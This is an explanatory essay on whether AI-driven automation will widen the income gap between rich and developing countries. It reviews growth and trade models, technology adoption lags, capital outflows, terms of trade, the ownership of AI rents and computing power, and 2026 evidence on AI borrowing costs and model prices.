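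On average, technologies reached a country 42 years after their invention. Personal computers and mobile phones took 14 years, and the internet took six. These figures include time that rich countries also spent waiting, so Latham-Proença instead uses the difference between early and late adopters (the 10th and 90th percentiles), which is about six years for the internet and personal computers and eight for mobile phones. He adds a few years because poorer countries use technologies less intensively after they arrive. The percentiles rank countries by when they adopted, not by income, so they are only a rough guide to the lag between rich and poor countries.

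New technologies have reached countries with shorter delays over two centuries, and the delays have shrunk faster outside the West. But the gap in how intensively Western and non-Western countries use these technologies has widened. Non-Western countries use them at about 47% of the Western level on average, and the shortfall is larger for recent inventions than for old ones. Even the smartphone, a fairly cheap consumer good, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, according to Coefficient Giving.

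The difference in intensity of use greatly affects income. Between 1820 and 2000, average income in Western countries relative to the rest of the world rose by a factor of 3.9. Comin and Mestieri used a growth model in which countries differed only in when technologies arrived and how intensively they used them, and it produced a factor of 2.95, or about 75% of the actual increase. When they kept the intensity gap at its pre-industrial level, the model's relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. Late arrival accounts for about half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence, but low intensity of use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth century.

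This is a problem for a model in which poorer countries differ only in automating later. If a country never uses a technology as intensively as the frontier does, its use levels off below the frontier's, which a lag cannot reproduce. Latham-Proença acknowledges this and treats the extra years of lag as a simple, conservative approximation.

More recent data are somewhat more encouraging. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the dataset to 31 technologies and finds that the intensity gap widened for those invented before 1990 but narrowed for later ones. By its measure, developing countries use 4G mobile networks 35% more intensively than advanced economies do.

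However, the later group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data measure how many people live within range of a network, not whether or how they use it. For personal computers and the internet, which are closer to what automation requires, Fink and colleagues still put developing countries at about half the advanced-economy level or less. Their results therefore support a short arrival lag for AI, but are little help in predicting how soon firms in poorer countries will use it productively.

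### Could the gap be smaller or larger?

Many economists would reject the growth assumption. According to Coefficient Giving, most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of about 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. If frontier growth rose only to 5%, a ten-year lag would reduce developing countries' income by about a quarter, and their share of world GDP would fall from 20% to about 17%.

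Latham-Proença replies that these forecasters do not assume full automation, and that people who expected rapid AI progress have been more accurate than sceptics over the past five years. Better predictions about what AI can do are some evidence about growth, but they don't show how much capital an automated economy would need. He also concedes that his argument matters much less if robots can't do most physical work. Poor countries with many young workers could then specialise in physical goods for export.

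The model also leaves out trade and capital flows. Faster growth at the frontier could raise demand for poor countries' exports. Latham-Proença expects this to help mainly sellers of minerals, energy and tourism, because automated factories at the frontier would compete with low-wage manufacturing. He also expects capital to flow towards the frontier, which would lengthen the lag, but foreign companies could instead shorten it by building automated factories in poor countries. Those factories would raise GDP more than GNI, but the model can't show this difference because it doesn't include who owns the machines.

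Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, raised a more basic objection in a comment that Coefficient Giving quotes. He argues that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Much of the world still lacks full access to electricity or makes little effective use of computers, generations after the leading economies adopted them. The few countries that did catch up used low wages to enter export industries and reinvested what they earned, but AI may automate the kind of work they started with.

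Latham-Proença agrees that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country will eventually reach the frontier's level of automation. Suppose the frontier automates everything and a poorer country stops at 75% of its remaining tasks. Automation would then add 16 percentage points to the frontier's growth and about 10 to the poorer country's. The resulting gap would double roughly every 12 years while both boosts lasted, however quickly the poorer country had started. The evidence on intensity of use makes such a permanent shortfall in automation a serious possibility, and it would reduce developing countries' share of world GDP by much more than a ten-year delay would.

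The lag could also be shorter than history suggests, because AI may speed up its own spread. For example, a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers might use an AI model instead. AI chatbots have already spread unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly within two years of its release, well above what one would predict from past technologies. Fink and colleagues note that the American share of traffic to generative AI services fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% within a month.

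Poorer countries use AI less than rich ones, even though using a chatbot costs much less than automating a factory. Latham-Proença considers AI's help with technical work a reason for hope, but doubts that it can overcome expensive capital, low wages and missing equipment. He also notes that the historical lags in adoption were for technologies with ordinary returns. Much larger returns could speed up adoption where firms lack a reason to invest, but would help less where they lack electricity or foreign currency.

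Governments at the frontier might also slow automation with regulation while poorer countries allowed it. Latham-Proença expects competition between the United States, China and Europe to limit such rules. Even if rich democracies regulated heavily, he thinks the Gulf states or richer middle-income countries would benefit before the poorest countries.

### What happens after the transition?

Latham-Proença stops the calculation after 25 years and describes four possible sequels.

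| Sequel | What happens to growth | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | It stays high everywhere | It remains at about fivefold |
| Fade | The AI boost ends, first at the frontier and later elsewhere | It closes |
| Singularity | It keeps accelerating | It keeps widening |
| Convergence | Poorer countries grow faster than the frontier | It closes |

The plateau makes the loss effectively permanent. Developing countries would keep their half-point advantage in ordinary growth, but at that rate they would need about 300 years to regain their present income relative to the frontier.

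In the scenario where the boost fades, the delayed countries keep it for ten years after the frontier loses it. They grow faster than the frontier during those years, which eliminates the loss caused by the lag.

Whether the boost fades depends largely on whether automation is complete. In Latham-Proença's production function, capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines perform. As long as people do some of the tasks, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to the rate at which workers' productivity improves. The growth rates of 12.1% and 7.7% under partial automation would then be temporary. If every country eventually reached the same level of automation, the gap would close, though this could take many decades if people did only a small part of the work. Under full automation these diminishing returns don't occur, so the plateau is the natural result.

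In a singularity, the early leaders could gain enough power to make their advantage permanent, although extreme abundance might make differences in income unimportant. Latham-Proença considers this case too uncertain to analyse. At high growth rates, poor countries would catch up only if growth came mainly from ideas they could copy freely. He doubts this will happen by default, because he expects most of the gains during the transition to come from expensive machines that somebody owns.

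Even a temporary gap would be costly. Coefficient Giving estimates that shortening the ten-year lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of annual world GDP. That figure assumes full automation and a whole boost to growth that arrives a year earlier. Cheaper credit or reliable electricity could bring the boost forward by making machines cheaper to use. Subsidising a $50,000 robot to replace a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe would not, because the worker is still cheaper.

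## Could developing countries become poorer in absolute terms?

Automation in rich countries could make poor countries poorer by drawing away the capital their workers use, or by lowering the price of the goods they sell. Neither can happen in Latham-Proença's model, which leaves out trade and capital flows. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020; journal version 2022), Alonso, Berg and three colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built a model in which both can happen.

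### Two regions and three inputs

Firms in the model use workers, ordinary capital such as buildings and lorries, and "robots", a label for any machine or software that does a worker's job. Robots can replace workers, while ordinary capital makes both more productive. The production function is

Y = A × K^0.35 × X^0.65,

where K is ordinary capital and X is the combined work of people and robots. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of the inputs don't explain.

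The model has a rich region and a poor region with equal populations. In the basic version, they differ only in total factor productivity (TFP). The poor region's TFP is about a fifth of the rich region's, but its income per person is only a fifteenth, because low productivity also discourages investment. This is roughly the income gap between the United States and low-income countries. Income from robots starts at 4% of total income in the rich region. Robot productivity then doubles in both regions over the same four years and stays at the new level.

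The results depend on the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, σ. Alonso and colleagues try values from one to three. Across 43 countries in 2010, 1% higher manufacturing wages were associated with about 1.65% more robots per worker. Two studies they cite estimate the elasticity between workers and computing equipment at between 2.1 and 3.3. This evidence is indirect, but it is compatible with the finding that capital as a whole has complemented labour until now, because the model's robots are a small and unusual part of capital.

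### Robots earn most where wages are high

A firm that pays high wages saves more by buying a robot. In the model, the ratio of robots per worker in the rich region to robots per worker in the poor region equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power σ. Wages are about 14 times as high in the rich region, so it has 200 times as many robots per worker if σ is two and 2,800 times as many if σ is three. Because the poor region has so few robots, it gains very little when robots improve.

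The model's equations give the long-run effect of doubling robot productivity as

GDP after / GDP before = [(1 − s) / (1 − 2^(σ − 1) × s)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where s is the robots' share of what firms pay for robots and workers together. In the rich region s is 6.2%. In the poor region it is 0.5% if σ is two and 0.03% if σ is three. Alonso and colleagues report the 39% gain in the last row of the table, and the other entries follow from their equations and settings. (When σ is exactly one, the formula takes a simpler form and both regions gain equally.)

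| Elasticity (σ) | Robots per worker at the start, rich region relative to poor | Long-run GDP gain, rich region | Long-run GDP gain, poor region | Income gap afterwards (from 15 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15 times |
| 2 | 200 times | 15% | 0.9% | 17 times |
| 3 | 2,800 times | 39% | 0.15% | 21 times |

The poor region falls further behind without becoming poorer. If σ is three, its share of the two regions' output drops from 6.3% to 4.6%, but its GDP ends up slightly higher than before.

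These results describe the poorest countries better than middle-income ones. A country with a fifth of the rich region's income would gain 2.8% instead of 0.9% if σ is two. Middle-income countries also had almost 24% of the world's industrial robots by 2016, up from about 5% in 2010, although China accounted for most of the increase.

Alonso and colleagues consider only one doubling. If σ is three, just over two doublings would bring the rich region to Y = AK growth, where machines can drive growth without more workers. If capital couldn't cross borders, the poor region would need nearly six doublings. With one doubling every three years, it would reach that point about 11 years after the rich region. This is close to Latham-Proença's ten-year lag, but here the delay comes entirely from the difference in productivity.

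### Capital can leave the poor region

Capital earns the same return in both regions until robots improve. It then earns more in the rich region, because firms there want more robots and more of the ordinary capital that complements them. Households in the poor region lend their savings abroad instead of replacing worn-out machines at home. If σ is three, the poor region's capital stock shrinks for a long time and its GDP falls.

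According to the production function, if the interest rate rises from its long-run level of 4.2% to 5.2%, a region with almost no robots loses about 15% of its capital stock once investors have adjusted, and its GDP and wages fall by about 5%. The losses disappear when the interest rate returns to 4.2%.

Wages also fall at first in the rich region, because firms replace workers before they have built up enough ordinary capital to make the remaining work more valuable. Wages fall further in the poor region and take longer to recover.

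If capital can't cross borders, the interest rate in the poor region barely moves and its GDP doesn't fall. Long-run GDP is the same whether or not capital can move, since the interest rate eventually returns to 4.2% in both regions. But residents can consume more in the long run if capital can move, because they end up owning claims on robots in the rich region, which raises their GNI above their GDP. Closing borders to capital removes almost all of this gain.

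So the same outflow that lowers the poor region's GDP for a time raises its residents' income later. But the gains go to people with savings to lend. Workers without savings lose wages during the transition and get no interest from abroad, and labour's share of the poor region's GNI falls substantially. The model also assumes that neither region starts with foreign debt. A government that already owes money abroad would pay the higher interest rate instead of earning it.

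### Why so little capital flows to poor countries already

Capital may leave a place even though it is scarce there. In 1990 the economist Robert Lucas calculated that if India and the United States differed only in capital per worker, the fifteenfold income gap between them would mean that capital earned about 58 times as much in India. With returns that different, investors would have stopped building in America, but they didn't. This is known as the Lucas paradox.

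Lucas found that adjusting for differences in workers' skills cut the ratio from 58 to about five. Other explanations include differences in productivity and the risk that a borrower defaults or a government seizes property. Alonso and colleagues assume that productivity accounts for the whole income gap, so in their model capital earns no more in the poor region than in the rich one, and investors have no higher return to keep them there when robots improve elsewhere.

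If risk keeps investors away from poor countries, a machine there may produce more than the same machine in a rich country, but lenders demand the difference as compensation for the risk. A rise in world interest rates would still make some projects in poor countries unprofitable. Many developing countries are net borrowers, so they would experience this mainly as more expensive credit and fewer new loans, and less as an outflow of their own savings.

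Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, reach a similar result with a different model. In it, each country is too small to affect the world interest rate, and people of different ages save different amounts. Advanced economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. Emerging and developing economies adopt it later, and the rising cost of capital slows their growth in the meantime. The divergence is temporary but may last a long time.

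### Is the AI boom making credit more expensive?

AI companies have quickly become large borrowers. *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies and data-centre developers issued almost $368 billion of bonds in 2026 up to late October, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025. This was under 6% of all bonds issued worldwide but about a third of the increase in global issuance. Only Germany, the European Union and Italy issued more than Amazon.

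Emerging-market governments sold $45 billion of international bonds between 1 July and mid-October, down from $91 billion a year earlier, according to 金融界's *美国银行策略师称AI基建债务融资热潮令科技巨头与政府争资，推高发展中国家借款成本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The average yield (the interest rate investors demand) on emerging markets' dollar bonds rose by nearly one percentage point. Bank of America strategists attributed the rise partly to competition from AI borrowers, and also to expensive oil, geopolitical worries and higher central bank rates.

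Governments with investment-grade ratings, the safest borrowers, cut their bond sales by 56%, while sales by other governments fell by only about a third. This is hard to explain if lenders are shutting out weak borrowers. Investment-grade governments may have cut more because they compete most directly with Amazon and Alphabet for buyers, or because they could wait for better terms. Three and a half months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

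Other causes were at work well before the surge in AI borrowing. In *Financing development*, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, counts 99 developing countries where rising interest payments reduced the revenue available for development between 2018 and 2024. In April the IMF (2026) attributed a sharp rise in government bond yields to the war in the Middle East and the inflation markets expected from it. Higher energy prices and a stronger dollar added to the strain on emerging markets.

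Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, accepts that AI investment is raising borrowing costs but doubts that a lack of capital is the main problem for emerging markets. In *Världsbankschefen* (Stenlund, 2026), he says the Bank mobilised $112 billion in the past year, about three times as much as three years earlier. That figure covers one lender with a public mandate, so it is weak evidence about what private investors charge. Broader figures in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) also support his doubt. Foreign investors' flows to emerging markets were about 2.6% of those economies' GDP in 2025. This was low by pre-pandemic standards because of China, while other emerging markets received capital at about the same pace as in the mid-2010s. These figures predate most of the 2026 borrowing.

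The effect on output is even harder to estimate than the effect on interest rates. In *从美国到欧洲，AI融资热下暗藏“债券过剩”风险？* (冯, 2026), an economist at Oxford Economics says that a one-percentage-point rise in ten-year government yields lowers American GDP by 0.1% to 0.3%. If AI caused a third of the rise in yields since February, it may have lowered American GDP by about 0.1%. He added that in economies with little to gain from the AI boom, the spillovers could cancel a considerable part of the growth it brings.

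If AI also caused a third of the one-point rise in emerging markets' yields, the production function in Alonso and colleagues' model would imply a loss of just under 2% of GDP. This is a high-end guess, because it assumes that the rise lasts until the capital stock has fully adjusted and that firms' cost of capital rises as much as their government's. So far there is evidence that AI has contributed to higher borrowing costs, but not that it has measurably reduced any developing country's GDP.

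Policymakers in developing countries have started to take the risk seriously. In November South Africa's central bank warned that AI companies compete with governments for long-term funds when they borrow, which could push up government bond yields, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *South Africa's Central Bank Flags AI Borrowing as a Sovereign Yield Risk* (2026).

### When the price of unskilled work falls

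The losses from capital outflows are temporary in the model. To get a permanent fall in GDP, Alonso and colleagues add two skill levels and two traded goods. In this version, robots replace only unskilled workers and make skilled workers more productive. Skilled workers make up 30% of the workforce in the rich region and 2% in the poor region.

When the model has two skill levels but only one good, the income gap still widens, though by less. If σ is three, the rich region's long-run gain is 23% instead of 39%, because skilled workers are in fixed supply and become more expensive as the number of robots grows. Unskilled wages in the rich region fall permanently, by about 5% with the paper's parameter values. They barely change in the poor region, because it has few robots.

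The second good introduces the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Skilled workers receive 35% of the income from making one good and 25% from making the other. The poor region makes only the less skill-intensive good. Better robots reduce demand for unskilled workers, which lowers their wages. The price of the good that relies on them most then falls, so the poor region's exports buy fewer imports.

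Investment then falls too, because firms pay for machines in the more expensive good. The model's equations imply that in a region with almost no robots, a 10% fall in the price of its product eventually reduces its output by 5.5% and its GDP, measured in the other good, by 15%. The poor region's direct gain from better robots is only about 0.1% if σ is three, so even a price fall of a fraction of 1% is enough to leave it poorer. The rich region makes more of the cheaper good than before, since its own robots can now produce it.

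This result requires robots to replace unskilled workers. If they replaced skilled workers, the price of the poor region's exports would rise. The result also requires the poor region to specialise in goods that robots can make. A country that earns its foreign currency from beach holidays would not face competition from robots in the same way, though its earnings would still depend on its customers' incomes.

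### Losers with no winners to tax

Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) argues more generally that a technology that enriches the world can impoverish whole countries. Suppose a country produces $10 billion of goods a year, including $3 billion of clothing that it exports to pay for $3 billion of imported food and fuel. If automated factories abroad push the world price of clothing down by 20%, the same exports earn $2.4 billion. The country can then buy 20% less food and fuel, and its real income falls by about 6%.

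Suppose automation cuts the world price of shirts by 20%, so a country that exports them earns less from the same number of shirts. Its GDP at constant prices doesn't change, so the usual growth figures would miss the loss. If automation also made the country's imports 20% cheaper, there would be no loss. AI makes poor countries poorer in this way only if it lowers the price of what they sell by more than the price of what they buy.

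If the winners and losers from automation lived in the same country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers. In the clothing example, the winners are shoppers and factory owners abroad. No institution can tax them on behalf of the exporting country, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would agree to create one. In a country close to subsistence, such a loss could cause hunger.

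Their main model uses the Cobb–Douglas formula for world output and represents automation as a rise in a, capital's share of income. Firms adopt the new technique only if capital is plentiful enough for it to raise output. If capital per worker is twice the minimum that makes the switch worthwhile, and a rises from 0.3 to 0.4, world output grows by 7%. But wages fall by 8%, and so does the price of goods that countries make with labour alone.

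Who loses depends on who owns the capital. Under the same conditions, a small rise in *a* makes a country poorer if its residents own less than about 43% of the world average capital per worker. Workers gain if capital is plentiful enough for the rise in output to outweigh labour's smaller share. With *a* at 0.3, this requires more than about 4.2 times the capital per worker at which the new technique becomes worthwhile.

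Exporters of natural resources face the same problem if AI helps firms use less oil or metal. Under the equivalent formula, resource owners would almost never gain from an innovation that replaces resources when resources receive only 5% of world income, as they do now. But AI also uses resources. Korinek and Stiglitz expected it to reduce demand for energy and raw materials on balance, even though data centres use a lot of power, while Latham-Proença expects the boom to help sellers of minerals and energy. Both could be right about different exporters, since a technology that saves oil may need more rare earth metals.

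The wage losses in the two-input model may not last. Higher returns lead investors to accumulate capital, which pushes wages back up. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate doesn't change, workers must eventually gain. Long-run wages rise in the simplest version of Alonso and colleagues' model for the same reason. A permanent loss requires a third input that investors can't increase, such as skilled labour in Alonso and colleagues' model or land and minerals in Korinek and Stiglitz's. Whoever owns the scarce input can take more than the total gain, leaving others worse off.

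Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI, like other information technologies, favours "superstar" firms, which are based in a few countries and sell to the whole world. Their dominance makes poor countries' terms of trade more likely to worsen. Competition forces clothing factories to pass the savings from automation on to shoppers abroad, but a company with little competition can keep the price of AI services high even as its own costs fall. A poor country would then sell its exports for less without getting cheaper imports.

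## Does it matter which jobs are automated first and who owns the AI?

The permanent losses in Alonso and colleagues' model depend on robots replacing unskilled workers. Today's AI is better at office work than at physical work, so it may first replace skilled workers, who are more common in rich countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, puts 14.2% of existing jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries.

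### How trade links wages across countries

Economists usually work out what this does to wages with the Heckscher–Ohlin model, which Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin developed about a century ago. In the model, all countries have the same technology but different supplies of skilled workers, unskilled workers and other inputs. Each country exports goods that make heavy use of the inputs it has in abundance. Bangladesh therefore exports clothing, while Switzerland exports medicines.

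In the model, trade also equalises pay for each kind of work, even if nobody migrates. Suppose a crate of shirts takes one hour of skilled work and four hours of unskilled work, while a piece of software takes four skilled hours and one unskilled hour. The crate sells for $40 and the software for $85 everywhere. If competition keeps prices equal to costs, the only wages that fit both prices are $20 an hour for skilled work and $5 for unskilled work. Any country that makes both goods has to pay those wages. Average incomes still differ, because some countries have a larger proportion of skilled workers.

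### When AI supplies the skilled work

Imagine a world of 100 people, with 20 in the North (rich countries) and 80 in the South (developing countries, including China). Twelve people in the North are skilled, and so are eight in the South. Since trade equalises wages, one formula can describe the whole world economy:

world output = $20,000 × √(S × U),

where S is the number of skilled workers and U the number of unskilled workers. A worker's wage is the output that one more such worker adds, which is $10,000 × √(U/S) for a skilled worker and $10,000 × √(S/U) for an unskilled one. With 20 skilled and 80 unskilled workers, these wages are $20,000 and $5,000 a year. The average is $14,000 in the North and $6,500 in the South, a ratio of 2.2.

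If AI now does the work of 60 skilled people, S rises to 80, the same as U, and both wages become $10,000. Skilled pay halves because AI competes with skilled workers, and unskilled pay doubles because skilled and unskilled work are complements. The skill premium, the extra pay for skilled work, disappears, and so does the wage gap between North and South. Software, which used to cost about twice as much as a crate of shirts, now costs the same, so the South can buy more with its exports. The reverse happens when robots replace unskilled workers.

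More AI can't push skilled pay below unskilled pay, because skilled people can take unskilled jobs. Once AI does the work of 400 skilled people, everyone in the example does unskilled work and earns $20,000.

### Who receives the AI rents?

People can receive income from owning AI as well as from wages. In the first AI case, the 60 AI "workers" also earn $10,000 a year each, or $600,000 in total, which goes to the owners of the models, chips and data centres. The example ignores running costs, so all of this is AI rent. If the North owns 80% of the AI, rents add $24,000 to income per person in the North and $1,500 in the South.

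| Case | Average wage | Income per person, North | Income per person, South | Income ratio | Share of rents the South needs to keep the original ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $14,000 in the North, $6,500 in the South | $14,000 | $6,500 | 2.2 | none |
| AI does the work of 60 skilled people | $10,000 in both | $34,000 | $11,500 | 3.0 | 40% |
| AI does the work of 400 skilled people | $20,000 in both | $100,000 | $25,000 | 4.0 | 50% |

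The South gets richer in both AI cases, and its wages catch up completely, but its share of world income (GNI) falls from 65% to 57.5% in the first case and 50% in the second. Its share of world GDP depends on where the data centres are. In the 60-worker case, the South would produce 50% of world GDP if all the data centres were in the North and 87.5% if they were all in the South, but its residents' incomes would be the same.

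The last column of the table comes from a simple condition. Let r be rents as a share of world income, n the South's share of the population and v its share of world income before AI. Once wages are equal, the South keeps its original share of income only if it owns this fraction of the rents:

f = [v − (1 − r) × n] / r.

If r is 37.5%, n is 80% and v is 65%, then f is 40%. As r rises, the South's wage gains can offset less, and f approaches v when rents make up nearly all income.

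A 2026 application of the Heckscher–Ohlin model to AI also assumes that the North owns 80% of the rents, and it likewise finds that wages converge while incomes diverge. With its parameters, the South would need about two-thirds of the rents to keep inequality from rising. This threshold depends on the parameters, but it is high whenever rents are large, because the South's share must be divided among most of the world's people.

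### Who owns AI capital now?

In the same application, the South's current share of AI capital is a low single-digit percentage. That is probably a little too low if the South includes China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies alone own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, excluding smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone owned about a quarter.

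That leaves about 24% for everyone else, including smaller American cloud companies and AI developers such as xAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives no breakdown by country, so it doesn't show the South's share directly. But even if all of that 24% belonged to owners in developing countries, the South including China would have about 29%, below all the thresholds above.

Figures on where data centres are located overstate the South's position. Low- and middle-income countries have 23% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), but Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reported that the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1%. Most data centres were not built for AI, and Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America's combined share of AI computing capacity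 at 3%. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre also earns mainly from land leases and electricity, and those payments stay about the same even if the AI running there becomes ten times as valuable.

Chip ownership is also an imperfect guide to who receives the profits, because the companies have shareholders all over the world. Shares in AI developers have been harder to get than shares in Google or Amazon. Trammell and Patel point out that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI, but an American can't do so through an ordinary retirement account. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi invested in Anthropic before it filed in October to sell shares to the public. So a country doesn't need its own AI developer to collect AI rents, but these funds come from some of the richest places in the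 world.

If the South received 3% of the rents instead of 20%, its average income in the 60-worker case would be $10,225, and the income ratio would be 3.8 instead of 3.0. The South would still be much better off than before, because most of its gain comes from wages.

### Could competition eliminate the rents?

Rents exist only while AI sells for more than it costs to provide. If suppliers can add capacity freely and compete on price, the price falls to the cost of chips and electricity, and users receive the gains. Suppose an AI worker in the example costs $2,500 a year to run and sells for that amount. Firms then use AI equivalent to 1,600 skilled workers, because one more would add less than $2,500 to output. Every human, in both the North and the South, does unskilled work and earns $40,000. It no longer matters who owns the AI, because owners collect no rent.

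AI prices fell quickly in 2026. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported in mid-July that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut for its flagship software to compete with Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models. Two weeks later OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output. Without that cut, Luna would have compared badly on cost with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The Chinese news report *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (凤凰网, 2026) says that in August Google launched a model at half its predecessor's price and Anthropic cancelled a planned increase. It attributes the cuts partly to open models. Any company with suitable chips can run an open model, so nobody can keep charging much more for one than it costs to run.

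Prices can fall without reducing rents, however, because costs are falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped by a factor of five to ten a year. Profit margins are a better guide to rents, and AI developers' margins have been modest so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable donations, was 15% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the second. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, which is small compared with its quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

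Much of the revenue goes to the owners of computing capacity instead. In Sacra's figures, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. That includes both developing new models and serving customers. Nolan adds that the company paid significantly more for capacity at short notice than under its multi-year contracts. When computing capacity is this scarce, competition between AI developers can move rents to cloud companies and chipmakers without eliminating them. The five American companies with 71% of AI computing power are among those best placed to collect these rents.

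Competition is also weaker at the frontier. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million tokens of output, about 42 times as much as Luna. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, which is hard to justify unless they expect much larger profits. They could be wrong. If chip production catches up with demand and open models stay close to the best ones, the South could get most of the benefit of AI without owning any of it. The 2026 evidence supports this for older and smaller models, but not yet for the computing capacity that all models need.

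### Would wages really converge?

The wage side of the argument also has problems. Heckscher–Ohlin attributes the whole income gap to skills, whereas recent research attributes only about half of it to them. If skills account for half of the roughly eightfold gap between advanced and developing economies on a logarithmic scale, eliminating the skill premium would reduce the gap to about threefold. The remaining gap comes from differences in productivity, which cheap skilled work might or might not reduce.

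Trade also doesn't equalise wages as the model predicts. An accountant in Malawi earns a small fraction of what one in Seattle does. Research cited in danbjork's *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* finds slightly higher returns to a college degree in lower-income countries, whereas the model implies that education should raise pay by the same proportion everywhere. This suggests that skilled workers are especially scarce in lower-income countries, so AI that can do their work may be worth more to these countries than the model implies, if they have enough experts to supervise it.

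A bigger uncertainty is whether AI replaces skilled workers at all. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) describes a case in which AI makes good judgment more valuable, because people with better judgment can tell which AI suggestions are worth following. High-value work could then concentrate in places such as American innovation hubs. If AI raised skilled pay in the example from $20,000 to $30,000 and left unskilled pay unchanged, the wage gap between North and South would widen from 2.2 to 2.7, before counting rents.

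There is mixed evidence on which case is more likely. Ribeiro and Prettner, in *The Skill Premium Across Countries*, simulate both technologies in 52 countries and find that industrial robots tend to increase wage inequality between skill groups, while AI tends to reduce it. Such simulations depend heavily on which workers each technology replaces in the model. Experiments with customer-support agents, writers and consultants also find that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers. But Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, warns that these experiments leave out several ways AI could affect inequality. For example, a trial in a call centre can't show how many agents the company will still employ in five years.

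An early narrowing might also reverse. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do a task themselves or hand it to a machine. In many cases, inequality between the workers falls as the machines improve, then rises as the machines improve further.

Finally, the Heckscher–Ohlin model describes a single moment, so it leaves out growth, saving and education. In the 60-worker case, the South's income is 77% higher than before, and if people there saved some of it to buy AI capital, the South's share of the rents would rise over time. But if skilled work paid no more than unskilled work, young people would have much less reason to get an education, which has helped countries move into better-paid industries.

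### If robots later take over physical work

The gain in Southern wages lasts only while physical work still needs people. In the case where AI does the work of 400 skilled people, everyone earns $20,000. If the world then adds robots that do the work of 300 unskilled people, S and U both equal 400 and wages fall back to $10,000. World output doubles from $4 million to $8 million, but all of the increase goes to the owners of machines. Wages then stay at $10,000 however many more machines the world builds, as long as it adds both kinds in equal numbers.

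The effect on the South depends on how much it owns. Its average income rises slightly, from $25,000 to $27,500, if it receives 20% of the rents, but falls from $20,750 to $12,625 if it receives 3%. An income of $12,625 is still almost double what the South had before AI, but people there would have become much poorer within a few years, while the North's income tripled. The share of rents the South needs to keep the original income ratio rises to 63%, close to the two-thirds in the 2026 application.

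The order of automation therefore affects how much time the South has to save and invest. If robots arrive decades after office AI, Southern workers could earn high wages for a long time. If robots arrive within a few years, wages may fall again before workers have saved or invested much.

### Demand for human services

Alex Imas argues that human work will keep its value even if machines can produce every ordinary good. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls the part of the economy where people pay for human involvement the "relational sector". It includes teaching, nursing, hospitality, therapy and crafts. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

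Imas expects this sector to grow mainly because people buy different things as they get richer. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the difference was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between agriculture, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

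He adds that people want some things more when others can't have them. In experiments, buyers were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that other people would be randomly excluded from getting it. In the art-print experiment, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to AI-made work, apparently because buyers assumed that AI could always make another. Art prints are an easy case for this argument, and the result is weaker evidence that patients will pay extra for a human nurse.

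In a comment on the essay, Trammell repeats his point about new goods and adds that comparing rich and poor people today therefore can't show how spending changes over time. Imas replies to the broader argument by limiting his claim to the prediction that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He doesn't predict that labour's share of income will rise.

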